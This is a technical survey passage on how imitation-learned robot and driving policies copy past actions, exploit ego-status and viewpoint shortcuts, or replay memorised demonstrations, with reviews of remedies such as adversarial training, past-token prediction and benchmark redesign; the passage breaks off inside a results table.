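In 2020, Wen and colleagues showed that imitating policies copy past actions, without adding anything to the input. On six simulated robots, they hid the joint velocities and external forces from the policies, leaving only positions. A policy then needs at least two successive observations to tell how fast the joints are moving, but those observations also reveal roughly what action it just took. The demonstrators were policies trained by trial and error with the full information.

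To measure copying, the researchers ran each cloned policy and trained a small network to predict its next action from its previous nine. A low error means that the policy's actions can be predicted from its earlier ones, without information about its surroundings. The cloned policy's error was lower than the demonstrator's on every task, by a factor of about 3 on HalfCheetah (a running robot with two legs) and 38 on Humanoid. With cloned policies, a Walker2d robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some HalfCheetah robots never started to move.

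To address this, Wen and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its history, and trained the policy to make that recovery harder. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs, because the previous action resembles the current one, which the policy has to predict. They therefore also gave the adversary the correct current action. Hiding what the two actions have in common then doesn't hinder the adversary, so training removes only the information specific to the previous action. The method also adds noise to the summary and penalizes the network for passing on more information than it needs.

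The table gives the average reward per episode, where higher is better.

| Task | One observation | Two observations | Two observations with the remedy | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

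History improved performance on five of the six tasks even though the policies were copying past actions, and the small drop on Humanoid was within the spread between training runs. A policy can therefore copy too much and still perform better with history than without it. Comparing policies with and without history, as many later studies do, would not reveal the copying in most of these tasks.

The remedy did more than remove the previous action. On HalfCheetah, noise alone raised the reward to 1,260, as much as the adversary alone did. On Walker2d, noise alone reached 962 and the adversary alone 929. Noise makes a network less likely to rely on any weak cue, so some of the improvement may have come from suppressing cues other than the last action, or from plain regularisation.

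The Hopper results are better evidence that imitating the recordings more closely can be harmful. With the adversary alone, the policy had about ten times the error of plain cloning when predicting the demonstrator's next action, but its reward was more than twice as high (683 against 293).

Wen and colleagues also found that policies that copied past actions more earned a smaller share of the demonstrator's reward. That comparison has only six points, one for each task, and poor performance could also make a policy appear to copy more, since a robot that has fallen over may produce very predictable actions. They reported that their improvement on image inputs was not yet significant, which left open whether the remedy would help a robot with cameras.

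### Remedies for images, and a re-test

As the previous section showed, copying gives the best training score when the demonstrator changes action less often than a scene-reading policy makes mistakes. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) countered this by giving the changes more weight in training. To find them, they trained a small network to predict the demonstrator's action from past actions alone and picked out the moments it got wrong, typically when something had happened, such as a traffic light turning green.

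In a driving simulator, the weighting raised the success rate of a policy with history from 33% to 43%. A policy that saw only a single frame and the car's speed reached 43% without the weighting. In that test, the weighting offset the harm from history but did not make history useful. It helped more when the researchers hid the speed. The weighting can't help with events missing from the demonstrations, such as the removal of the toy car's roof.

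*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) splits the policy into two networks. The first takes the history and is trained to predict the change in action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. Copying the previous action doesn't help with this, because it always implies a change of zero. The second takes only the current frame and the first network's features, and outputs the action. The researchers block the second network's training signal from reaching the first, so that this signal cannot train the first to pass on the previous action.

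Their most useful experiment tested what the policy had learned. They took moments when the car was moving and replaced the whole history with copies of the current frame, so that the car seemed to have been standing still. The current view was unchanged and gave no reason to stop. The plain policy switched to stopping in 41% of cases and the new one in 16%. Standing cars are common in driving data, so the altered histories were probably not very unusual inputs for the policy. The test is therefore good evidence that the plain policy was inferring its action from past movement, but it doesn't show how many crashes or stalls the copying caused.

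Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, gave a formal definition of the harmful part of past-action information. Writing $A^I_t$ for the imitator's action and $A^E_t$ for the demonstrator's, they require

$$A^I_t \perp A^E_{t-1} \mid A^E_t.$$

Once the demonstrator's current action is known, the previous action should not help predict what the policy will do. The method estimates the violation of this condition directly from batches of data and adds it to the training loss as a penalty, so it needs no adversary. On Walker2d with two observations, the score rose from 53 to 80 on a scale where 100 is the target.

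Seo and colleagues also re-tested the earlier remedies in nine settings, eight with simulated robots and one with driving. Residual action prediction scored below plain cloning in all nine, keyframe weighting in seven and the adversarial method in four. However, Seo and colleagues had developed a competing method. Residual action prediction and keyframe weighting were also designed for images, while eight of the nine settings used joint positions. Still, a remedy that precisely removed the cause of the failure ought to hold up better than this when the inputs change.

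The researchers chose the strength of their method's penalty by running the policies and keeping the value with the best score. They report that results were sensitive to this choice, and they do not resolve how to make it from recordings alone. This is a practical weakness, because someone with a real robot would have to run many trials to find a good value.

In one experiment, they trained plain policies on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, and the policies that leaked more information about past actions scored lower. Because the policies differed in dataset size, a shortage of data could have caused both the leakage and the low scores. That would fit the theory that a policy is most likely to copy past actions when it interprets the scene poorly, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of copying on the scores from the effect of having little data.

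### The action predictability ratio

All of this work concerned policies that output one action at a time, and mostly ones that training pushes towards a single best guess. Torne and colleagues asked whether diffusion policies copy too. They adapted the 2020 measurement into a simple ratio:

$$\text{action predictability ratio} = \frac{\epsilon_{\pi^*}}{\epsilon_{\pi}}.$$

The ratio's numerator is the error of a small network that predicts the demonstrator's next action from past actions. The denominator is the error of the same kind of network on the policy's own rollouts. If the errors are 0.02 for the demonstrator and 0.01 for the policy, the ratio is 2 and the policy's actions are too predictable, as they would be if it copied its past actions. A ratio below 1 means the policy's actions depend less on past actions than the demonstrator's do. The 2020 version used the logarithm of this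 ratio, so zero meant the policy's actions were as predictable as the demonstrator's.

On three simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained by regression, which output one best guess, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies with the same long histories had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1. Torne and colleagues concluded that diffusion policies make too little use of their past actions.

The ratio is better evidence for the first half of that conclusion, that these policies are not mainly repeating their past actions, than for the second. A policy could score far below 1 because it ignores its past, reacts sharply to every change in the image, or moves erratically. The rollouts also reach different states from the demonstrations. A robot fumbling near the object after a missed grasp will produce less regular actions than a demonstrator who never missed.

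### Predicting the past as well as the future

Their remedy, past-token prediction, asks for more information about past actions, where the earlier remedies had removed it. Torne and colleagues trained the policy to output the actions of the past $k$ steps along with the usual chunk of future ones:

$$\hat{a}_{t-k:t+h} = \pi_\theta(o_{t-k:t}).$$

The policy can only get the past actions right if it infers from the images what the arm has been doing. As the researchers increased the number of past actions in the target from one to 16, the ratio rose towards the demonstrators' level and the success rate also rose.

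Adding the previous 16 actions to the input without changing the training objective did not have this effect, and the policy still performed poorly. Ordinary training did not lead the network to use the added information well. This is hard to explain as copying, since a policy inclined to copy could have taken the past actions directly from its input.

Training on long image histories is slow, so the method works in stages. It first trains the image-processing network with short histories, then freezes it and stores its output for every frame in the dataset. The part of the policy that generates actions then trains on long sequences of these stored outputs. In a comparison with a two-day limit, this matched the performance of ordinary training in 20% of the time and exceeded it within 40%. Training in stages works because past-token prediction helps almost entirely by improving the action-generating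 part. On the T-shaped block task, applying it to that part alone did as well as applying it to the whole policy, while applying it only to the image-processing network did much worse.

While it runs, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences, each with its own reconstruction of the past, and execute the one whose reconstruction best matches what the robot did. For policies with a limited training budget, going from one candidate to five added about five percentage points on three difficult tasks.

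Torne and colleagues tested policies on six simulated tasks. Four are existing benchmarks, and the team designed the other two to require memory. In one, a robot must put a square part on a peg and take it off twice before leaving it there. In the other, long-horizon ALOHA, an arm brings a block to the centre and returns it to where it started. The table gives success rates in percent. "Long" means a history of 16 frames, and the short-history policies used two.

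| Task | Diffusion, short | Diffusion, long | Diffusion, long, with past-token prediction | Regression, short | Regression, long | Regression, long, with past-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 | 40 |
| Square | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 | 74 |
| Tool hang | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 | 41 |
| Transport | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 | 63 |
| Long-horizon ALOHA | 28 | 20 | 98 | 43 | 100 | 99 |
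| Long-horizon square | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 | 90 |
| Average | 50 | 17 | 81 | 31 | 65 | 68 |

The long history severely reduced the success of diffusion policies, and past-token prediction more than recovered the loss, except on Push-T. For regression policies, the long history doubled the average success rate even without past-token prediction, which added little. The long history therefore helped the policies whose ratios showed copying and hurt those whose ratios showed none.

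With past-token prediction, policies also depended less on executing long chunks. When they replanned after every action, their average success on five tasks rose from 27% with two frames to 73% with 16. Replanning this often would let a robot respond immediately to a missing part, but none of these tests included a disturbance, so they do not show that it would respond correctly.

The four real-robot tasks required memory and used between 50 and 200 demonstrations. The robot had to move a block to the opposite side, transfer exactly two scoops, swap one mug for another, or swap one roll of tape for another. Policies with past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for policies with almost no history. Policies with a long history but no past-token prediction had success rates close to zero on three of the four tasks. On the tape task, policies with past-token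 prediction succeeded 80% of the time, and the other two kinds failed every time.

The failures also looked different. Robots with almost no history picked the wrong object or lost count of the scoops, as expected. Robots with a long history and no remedy missed their grasps and put things down in the wrong place. A policy that was copying its past actions would more likely continue a movement or stay still when it should change.

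### If copying is not what breaks diffusion policies

If Torne and colleagues are right, diffusion policies make too little use of past actions, so the remedies from 2020 to 2023 address a problem these policies do not have. Removing past-action information could even make them worse, although none of these experiments tested that on a diffusion policy.

The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. In both, regression policies copy past actions but usually still gain from history. An overlooked result in Chuang and colleagues' paper even gives some support to past-token prediction. When they trained their history network to predict the previous action, which should have encouraged copying, it still completed 47 successful drives, against 34 for the plain policy with history. Training it to predict the change in action gave 52 successful drives. Much of their improvement must therefore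 have come from something other than hiding the last action, perhaps from separating the history from the current frame.

The collapse of diffusion policies with long histories must depend at least partly on how they learn from those histories. Regression policies trained on the same recordings, with histories of the same length, succeeded on the square task 78% of the time, compared with 17% for the diffusion policy. Both kinds of policy could have picked up any spurious feature in the recordings, such as the position of an object, so the data alone can't explain the collapse. Random sampling can't fully explain it either, because diffusion policies with short histories also sampled each chunk afresh and did three times as well.

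The training recipe may also have contributed to the collapse. Torne and colleagues used the frozen image-processing network for all the policies in this comparison, including those without past-token prediction. That makes the comparison of the extra objective fair, but it also makes the long-history policies without that objective unlike those most laboratories would build, because laboratories usually train the whole network together. A different architecture or longer training might have avoided the collapse without a new objective. Other groups have since re-tested past-token prediction under other conditions.

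The ratio also cannot rule out every shortcut based on past actions. It detects a policy whose movements are more predictable from its earlier movements than the demonstrator's are. The policy that fits the toy car's roof always goes on to the next stage, but so does the demonstrator. Its actions are therefore as predictable as the demonstrator's, and its ratio is 1. Past-token prediction is meant to bring the ratio to 1, but a policy could reach that value and still ignore that someone has taken the roof off.

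## Driving tests in which good predictions hide poor control

Most robot laboratories have too few demonstrations to test whether more would remove a shortcut. Driving researchers can check this more easily, because some have thousands of hours of recordings. Their policies still learn to continue whatever the car is already doing, and tests on recordings often miss this.

### A stopped car that stays stopped

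In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained policies on up to 100 hours of driving by an automated demonstrator in the CARLA simulator. Each policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, but no past frames. The speed still reflects what the driver has just been doing, so a policy can learn the same kind of shortcut from it.

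Some of these policies stopped, for example at a red light, and then failed to start moving again. The researchers call this the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car usually stays still, so low speed predicts that the driver will not accelerate. When the policy is driving and doesn't accelerate, its speed stays at zero, so the input that predicts waiting never changes.

Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100, and in most conditions the policies trained on 10 hours drove best. All the recordings came from one town, and the researchers think the extra hours added too little variety. More hours of similar driving add departures from red lights and time spent waiting in roughly the same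 proportion, so the shortcut of predicting that a stopped car will stay stopped remains just as accurate.

That explains why the problem persists, but not why it gets worse. The worsening is also less certain than the problem itself, because results varied widely between training runs and the researchers trained only four policies for each dataset size. Of two policies trained on the same 10 hours of data with different random seeds, one often hit other cars and the other often stopped and ran out of time.

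As a remedy, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to detect visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road or a green light. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads. It rose only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

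### Hiding the past and inventing mistakes

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a driving policy on about 60 days of continuous real driving, or 26 million examples. The policy received a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights and other vehicles, with the car's own positions over the past eight seconds marked as a trail of dots. When the dots get closer together, the driver is braking. A policy can learn to rely on this cue and stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, so it never starts to slow down by itself.

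To prevent this, the researchers removed the trail from half the training examples, leaving only the car's current position. They also removed long periods when the car stood still, which probably reduced the inertia problem. Every policy they compared was trained with the trail removed from half the examples, so the results do not show how much that step helped. However, the final policy behaved correctly in 20 simulated scenes both with and without the stop sign, so it did respond to the right cause.

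Hiding the trail did not teach the policy to recover from mistakes. When the researchers started the car off-centre and at an angle before a curve, a policy trained by cloning with the trail hidden did not recover in any of the 20 tests. Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back into it. The researchers created synthetic examples by moving the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis, turning the car by up to 60 degrees there, and fitting a smooth path back to the original endpoint. They gave each synthetic example a tenth of the weight of a real one in training so that the policy would not learn to swerve.

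With these examples alone, the policy recovered in half of the 20 tests. It recovered in all of them only when the researchers also penalised predicted collisions and departures from the road, and gave imitation less weight. The final policy predicted human driving less accurately than the plain one on 10,000 held-out examples, but it drove much better. When it had to pass a parked car, it collided in 10% of tests, and the other versions collided in about half.

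### Scoring well without the cameras

Driving researchers often call a policy a planner when it outputs a path for the next few seconds. A common open-loop test uses nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, and measures how far the planned path lies from the path the human driver took.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, gave a small network no images, only the navigation command and the car's ego status (its velocity, acceleration and yaw angle). Its paths were 0.35 metres from the human's on average. VAD and UniAD, two leading camera-based planners that also received ego status, averaged 0.37 and 0.46 metres. Without ego status, their errors rose to 1.25 and 1.03 metres, worse than continuing straight at the current speed (0.83 metres). The driver is going straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so the car's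 current motion nearly determines its path over the next three seconds.

Li and colleagues then blanked out VAD's cameras. Its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, although it could no longer detect any vehicles or lanes. When they left the images alone and halved the speed given to the planner, the error rose to 3.19 metres. Part of that sensitivity is correct, because a car's speed affects where it can be in three seconds, so the small effect of blanking the cameras is better evidence of a shortcut.

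The average distance also did not show how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road. The network without images planned such paths 2.93% of the time, compared with 1.59% for UniAD.

### Changing the destination but not the past

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a closed-loop simulator and a benchmark in which past movement no longer predicts where the car should go. They kept the first second of each recording and changed the destination, so the car might have to turn left at a junction where the human went straight on. To find new destinations, they searched along the lanes for places about as far away as the human's endpoint that the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight. This turned 3,888 test scenes into 9,096.

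Zhou and colleagues tested MTR, an imitation planner trained on about 487,000 scenes. It reached 51% of the original destinations but only 21% in the enlarged set. This drop is weak evidence of copying, because MTR proposes six paths and follows the most likely one without knowing the destination. If the enlarged set includes the original destinations, a planner that reached 51% of those and none of the new ones would score 22%. Zhou and colleagues recognised that the comparison was unfair, so they ran a version that follows whichever of the six paths ends nearest the destination, and it reached 31%.

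They then added reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. The combined policy used MTR's internal features and learned in the simulator. It was rewarded for making progress and arriving, and penalized for crashing, leaving the road and controlling the car abruptly. The table gives the outcomes on the enlarged set as percentages.

| Training | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road | None of these |
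|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, using the path nearest the destination | 31 | 16 | 9 | 45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 33 | 56 | 7 |
| Both | 50 | 22 | 27 | 1 |

The last column counts the runs that Zhou and colleagues call "stuck", which would also include a car that drove safely to the wrong place. Adding reinforcement learning almost eliminated these runs, but fewer than half of them became arrivals, and the rest became collisions or departures from the road. The simulated traffic may also cause some collisions. Replaying the human's own driving in the original scenes, among cars that reacted to it, led to a collision 18% of the time.

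The combined policy also received the destination as an input, which the imitation planner did not, so the improvement could come partly from knowing where to go. Knowing the destination was not enough by itself, since the policy trained only by reinforcement learning also received it but rarely arrived. An imitation planner trained with the destination as an input would have made a fairer comparison.

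### Whether newer benchmarks close the loophole

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, leaves out the easiest scenes and scores a four-second plan for safety, progress and comfort. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how much a planner needs to see to do well on NAVSIM. They replaced a camera-based planner's view of the scene with stored data from earlier drives past the same place. The planner then had information about the road layout but not about the current traffic or the colour of the lights.

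With memories but no cameras, the planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. When it stopped correctly at a red light, the human was usually already braking as the test began, which was evident from the planner's starting speed and acceleration.

The same substitution did much more harm on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with longer routes in CARLA. With memories, the planner completed 9.5% of routes without an infraction, compared with 30.5% with cameras. Each route starts with the car standing still, so the planner can't use its initial motion to predict what a human would do next. But closed-loop testing does not always expose the shortcut. On HUGSIM, another closed-loop benchmark, the planner scored 32.2 with memories and 36.4 with cameras, perhaps because the scenarios came from 12 mostly straight routes.

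NAVSIM scores can still help rank ordinary planners. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores across eight planners. Distance from the human's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop scores across seven planners. The memory-based planner would not fit the NAVSIM trend, because its Bench2Drive driving score was 34.7, while a planner in their sample with almost the same NAVSIM score had 66.8.

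Closed-loop scores also have faults. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. The score and the time spent standing still had a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. A policy with the inertia problem would therefore score well on comfort. In Löwens and colleagues' comparison, the planner with neither cameras nor memories had the best comfort score but completed only 2.4% of its routes without an infraction.

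### Detecting an obstacle without braking enough

Large pretrained models can have the problem too. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. In 24 closed-loop simulations, a car ahead stopped and Alpamayo had to brake to avoid it. It slowed somewhat but still hit the car in 13 simulations.

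In a separate set of simulated scenes, a simple classifier could detect obstacles almost perfectly from Alpamayo's internal visual features. Yet removing the record of the car's own motion changed the distance the model planned to drive about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. When the researchers gave the path generator the obstacle's exact position and guided it towards stopping in time, Alpamayo stopped short of the other car in all 24 closed-loop simulations. The model could therefore represent the obstacle and produce a braking plan, but without that guidance the obstacle had too little effect on the plan.

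Leaving out ego status may not fix this. Cercola and colleagues tested a planner that receives video but no separate speed input, and it collided in the same scenes at the same rate. Successive video frames can also reveal speed, and this planner differed from Alpamayo in many other ways.

Gaps between open-loop and closed-loop results can have causes other than shortcuts. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six planners on ordinary turns in closed loop, and they passed 36% on average. Four of them had succeeded on 86–95% of turns in NAVSIM. Rotating the car by four degrees at the junction entrance made three of the policies tested fail a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise completed. Correcting the heading of the planned path fixed about half of the failed turns tested. These results point to covariate shift more than to copying, although some planners mostly stalled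 or missed the turn, which a shortcut could also explain. Further training on recordings raised another policy's pass rate from 19% to 51% on one benchmark, and a closed-loop stage using DAgger raised it to 76%.

### More hours, but few decisive moments

More data made driving policies worse in Codevilla and colleagues' single town, but it does not generally do so. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo report based on about 500,000 hours of driving, found that closed-loop results also improved with scale. But *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates that, after 8,192 hours of driving data, reducing the open-loop error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours. Lane changes improved more slowly with added data.

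Datasets this large should contain few chance correlations. However, continuing the current motion is still a good prediction, and more data helps a policy override it only if the recordings include enough moments when a driver changes what they are doing. *Not All History Helps* (2026) identifies braking, stopping and restarting as times when a planner's own earlier plans may mislead it.

Some of those moments hardly appear in recordings because good drivers avoid them. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of nuScenes frames in which a moving car was still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed. Suppose one frame in a million shows such a moment. At ten frames a second, 100 hours would contain about four such frames and 10,000 hours about 360. The larger set gives the policy more of them to learn from, but they are still only a millionth of the training data, so getting them wrong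 barely affects the average score. Collecting more ordinary driving does not change that proportion, but creating artificial examples or giving the rare ones more weight does. Robot laboratories can also stage such moments fairly easily by having someone move an object during a demonstration.

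## Memorised object positions and trajectories in policies without long histories

A car's speed gives some information about its past, so robot arms are a cleaner test of whether the failure can occur without a history. Many robot-arm policies receive only one or two frames, so any shortcut they learn must come almost entirely from the current scene.

### Replaying recorded actions

He and colleagues argue that a diffusion policy trained on few demonstrations works like a lookup table, finding the recorded images most similar to the current ones and replaying the actions that followed them. To test this, they used 30 demonstrations to teach a robot arm to grasp a cup. Each demonstration had the cup in a different place, with the places evenly spaced across the table except for an empty square in the middle. The policy received images from a fixed camera and one on the wrist. They used Chi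 and colleagues' standard code, in which the policy usually takes in two frames.

They compared the policy's paths with the recorded ones using a similarity score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\tau^{r}, \tau^{1})}{s(\tau^{1}, \tau^{2})}$$

Here $\tau^r$ is the policy's path, $\tau^1$ is the recorded path closest to it, $\tau^2$ is the second closest, and $s$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If the two recorded paths are 4 cm apart and the policy's path runs 0.2 cm from the nearer one, the score is 0.95. A path halfway between them scores 0.5.

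When the cup stood halfway between two recorded places, the path closely matched one of the nearest demonstrations. A policy that had learned how the reach depends on the cup's position should have scored about 0.5. The path also closely matched a demonstration when the researchers slowly moved the cup across the empty square, and when they moved it out of the fixed camera's view. They also added a hammer and a roll of tape, changed the shadows, and replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. The policy still produced a recorded sequence, and unfamiliar images mostly led to the same one or two sequences.

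The score measures only resemblance, so a robot that followed the wrong recording exactly and missed the cup would score 1. In the tests with distractors and replaced images, the cup stayed in a familiar place, and the policy chose the right recording in five of seven unfamiliar scenes.

The training objective itself favours replay. He and colleagues cite earlier work on image generators, which found that the objective has an exact optimum that can only reproduce training examples. Suppose training adds noise of size $\sigma$ to the recorded sequences $a_i$. The best estimate of the clean sequence behind a noisy one $x$ is then a weighted average:

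$$\hat{a}(x) = \frac{\sum_i a_i\, e^{-\|x-a_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-a_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

When the noise is large, many recordings contribute, but as it shrinks, the weight shifts to the nearest one. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and two recordings at distances 1 and 2 from $x$, the nearer one has 99.8% of the weight. A small network can only learn a smoothed approximation of this function, but a network with 100 million parameters can fit 30 demonstrations almost exactly.

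He and colleagues illustrate this with points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million parameters produced only those 20 points when trained on 20, but reproduced the whole outline when trained on 100,000. For the cup task, they also tried stopping training when the error on held-out demonstrations was lowest, a common precaution against overfitting. The error was lowest after about 650 steps, when the policy could not yet reproduce its training demonstrations.

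### An explicit lookup table

If diffusion policies only look up actions, a much simpler program should do as well. He and his colleagues built one called the Action Lookup Table. A small network turns the two camera images and the gripper's pose into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for two altered copies of the same moment, for instance with different colours or cropping, and different for different moments. The program stores a list for every recorded moment. When it runs, it finds the stored list most similar to the current one and executes the actions recorded from that moment on. If the similarity is below a threshold, it flags the scene as unfamiliar and can switch to a safe fallback.

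Using the table with a suitable threshold, the robot grasped the cup in every trial at the recorded positions, as it did with the diffusion policy. The table took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy, and used less than 1% as much memory. The threshold needed careful tuning. At a stricter setting, the program flagged most of the altered scenes as unfamiliar, including some for which it had found the right recording.

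Replay can also work when the cup is slightly off a recorded position. The robot executes only a short piece of a recording before it takes new images. If the wrist camera shows that the cup is off to one side, the next piece may come from a demonstration in which the cup was further to that side. The gripper's tolerance covers the remaining error. For example, if the recorded positions form a square grid with 4 cm spacing, a cup inside the grid is at most about 2.8 cm from a recorded position, which a wide gripper might tolerate. He et al. do not report how often the robot grasped cups between the recorded positions, or claim that the replayed actions were effective.

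The lookup depends on which images count as similar. A third program, which compared raw pixels, found the right recording every time at the familiar positions but completed only 63% of its runs on the robot. Small differences that build up during a run may change the raw pixels more than they change the trained network's output.

### When replay becomes a shortcut

Memorising actions is a different fault from using a spurious feature. If the cup's position determines which recording the policy replays, the policy is responding to the right cause, but coarsely. Memorisation becomes a shortcut when something else in the image determines which recording the policy replays.

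Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues note in *CIVIL* that if a bowl always stands beside the cup in the demonstrations, a robot can learn to reach for the spot next to the bowl. In their coffee-making task, robots trained with existing methods sometimes relied on the bowl and failed when it was gone. To prevent this, they have the teacher attach markers to the objects that matter and describe those objects during the demonstrations.

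The cup experiment also covers only one task, with a single demonstration per place, so the policy had little data from which to learn a smooth rule. In He and colleagues' drawings of other shapes, a large network trained on few points still filled in short stretches where the points were close together. He and colleagues expect larger datasets to bring real generalisation, but say they have tested only small ones.

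Replay could even explain why Chi and colleagues' robot went back to correct a block that someone had moved. The scene with the displaced block may have resembled an earlier moment in some demonstration, and replaying the demonstration from there would push the block back.

### Large datasets made of small ones

More data may not remove such shortcuts, because large robot datasets often combine many small ones. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million recordings from many laboratories. They found little variety within each laboratory's contribution and large differences between contributions. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

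To measure variety, they used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, and compared random pairs $u$ and $v$ from a sub-dataset $D$:

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{u,v \sim D}\left[e^{-t\|u-v\|^2}\right]}$$

The exponential is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for different ones, so a varied sub-dataset scores high. The constant $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. The measure of difference between sub-datasets is the same, except that $u$ and $v$ come from different sub-datasets. The robot data scored far lower on diversity than collections of ordinary photographs, which is unsurprising because the robot cameras were pointed at tabletops. We can't infer from this how much variety a robot needs.

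Their theory explains why the structure matters. Let $u$ now stand for what should determine the action, such as the object's position, and $v$ for something irrelevant, such as the camera's viewpoint. Suppose two equally large sub-datasets share no positions or viewpoints, and the two factors are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from, which is one bit of information about the position. As a share of the average information in the two factors, this is

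$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies (the variety, in bits) of both factors in both sub-datasets. With one position and one viewpoint in each, $C = 0$ and the viewpoint determines the position completely. With four equally common positions and four viewpoints in each, $C = 8$ and the share drops to a third. The viewpoint still rules out half of the eight positions, but the policy has to look at the object to choose among the other four.

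A second result, for overlapping sub-datasets, is stated too strongly. It implies that the correlation between position and viewpoint vanishes once both sub-datasets contain every position and viewpoint. Suppose one laboratory uses the left position 90% of the time and, independently, the left camera 90% of the time, while the other does the same with the right position and right camera. Both sub-datasets contain every position and viewpoint, but camera and position still match in 82% of all recordings. The proof works only if the shared positions and viewpoints are equally common in both sub-datasets. Adding a few demonstrations from the other camera may therefore leave a strong shortcut in place.

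Xing and colleagues tested the theory in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In one part of the training data, they paired one range of viewpoints with one set of bowl positions, and in the other part they paired a second range with a second set. They then swapped the pairings for testing. At worst, the policies never completed the task and headed for the position that had accompanied the viewpoint in training. Widening the range of viewpoints within each part of the training data, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced this behaviour in all three kinds of policy. Of these, the diffusion policy received two frames and MiniVLA received no history.

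More variety did not always help. When Xing and colleagues gave each of ten tasks its own viewpoint, instead of using two viewpoints across all of them, MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero. The ten viewpoints made the data more diverse, but each one also identified its task perfectly. The researchers chose their viewpoint ranges to find the point where policies switch to the shortcut, so the results don't show how often ordinary datasets reach that point.

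They repeated the test on a real arm with π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model. The robot picked up a tissue bag in 20 demonstrations filmed from the left and a snack bag in 20 filmed from the right. Both bags were always on the table. When the cameras were swapped, π0 followed the instruction in only 20% of trials. Human judges gave it a shortcut score of 0.6, where 1 means that the robot always went for the bag paired with that viewpoint in the demonstrations.

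Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides, raised success to 75% and lowered the shortcut score to 0. The new demonstrations never showed either bag from the other side, so π0 must have learned something more general about the viewpoint. Generating artificial images of each demonstration from the other camera's position raised success to 55%. Each condition had only about ten trials, but the gap between 20% and 75% is large.

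### Benchmarks that move the objects

Many groups report success rates above 95% on LIBERO, but its tests reuse the training tasks and shift the objects so little that the difference is hard to see. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, moved the objects further and tested π0, its successor π0.5 and the open-source model OpenVLA. π0 and OpenVLA failed completely once the target was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. The gripper often went to the old location. When object positions were changed in the suite of tasks with different goals, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

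When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than the results with moved objects, because no demonstration shows what to do when the bottle is missing, so the policy had no right action to learn. Moving the bottle leaves the task unchanged, and a policy that had located the bottle could still reach it.

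*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of the same tasks one at a time. The table shows success rates in percent for four of the ten policies it tested.

| Policy | Unchanged | Objects moved or added | Arm starts in another pose | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 31.6 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
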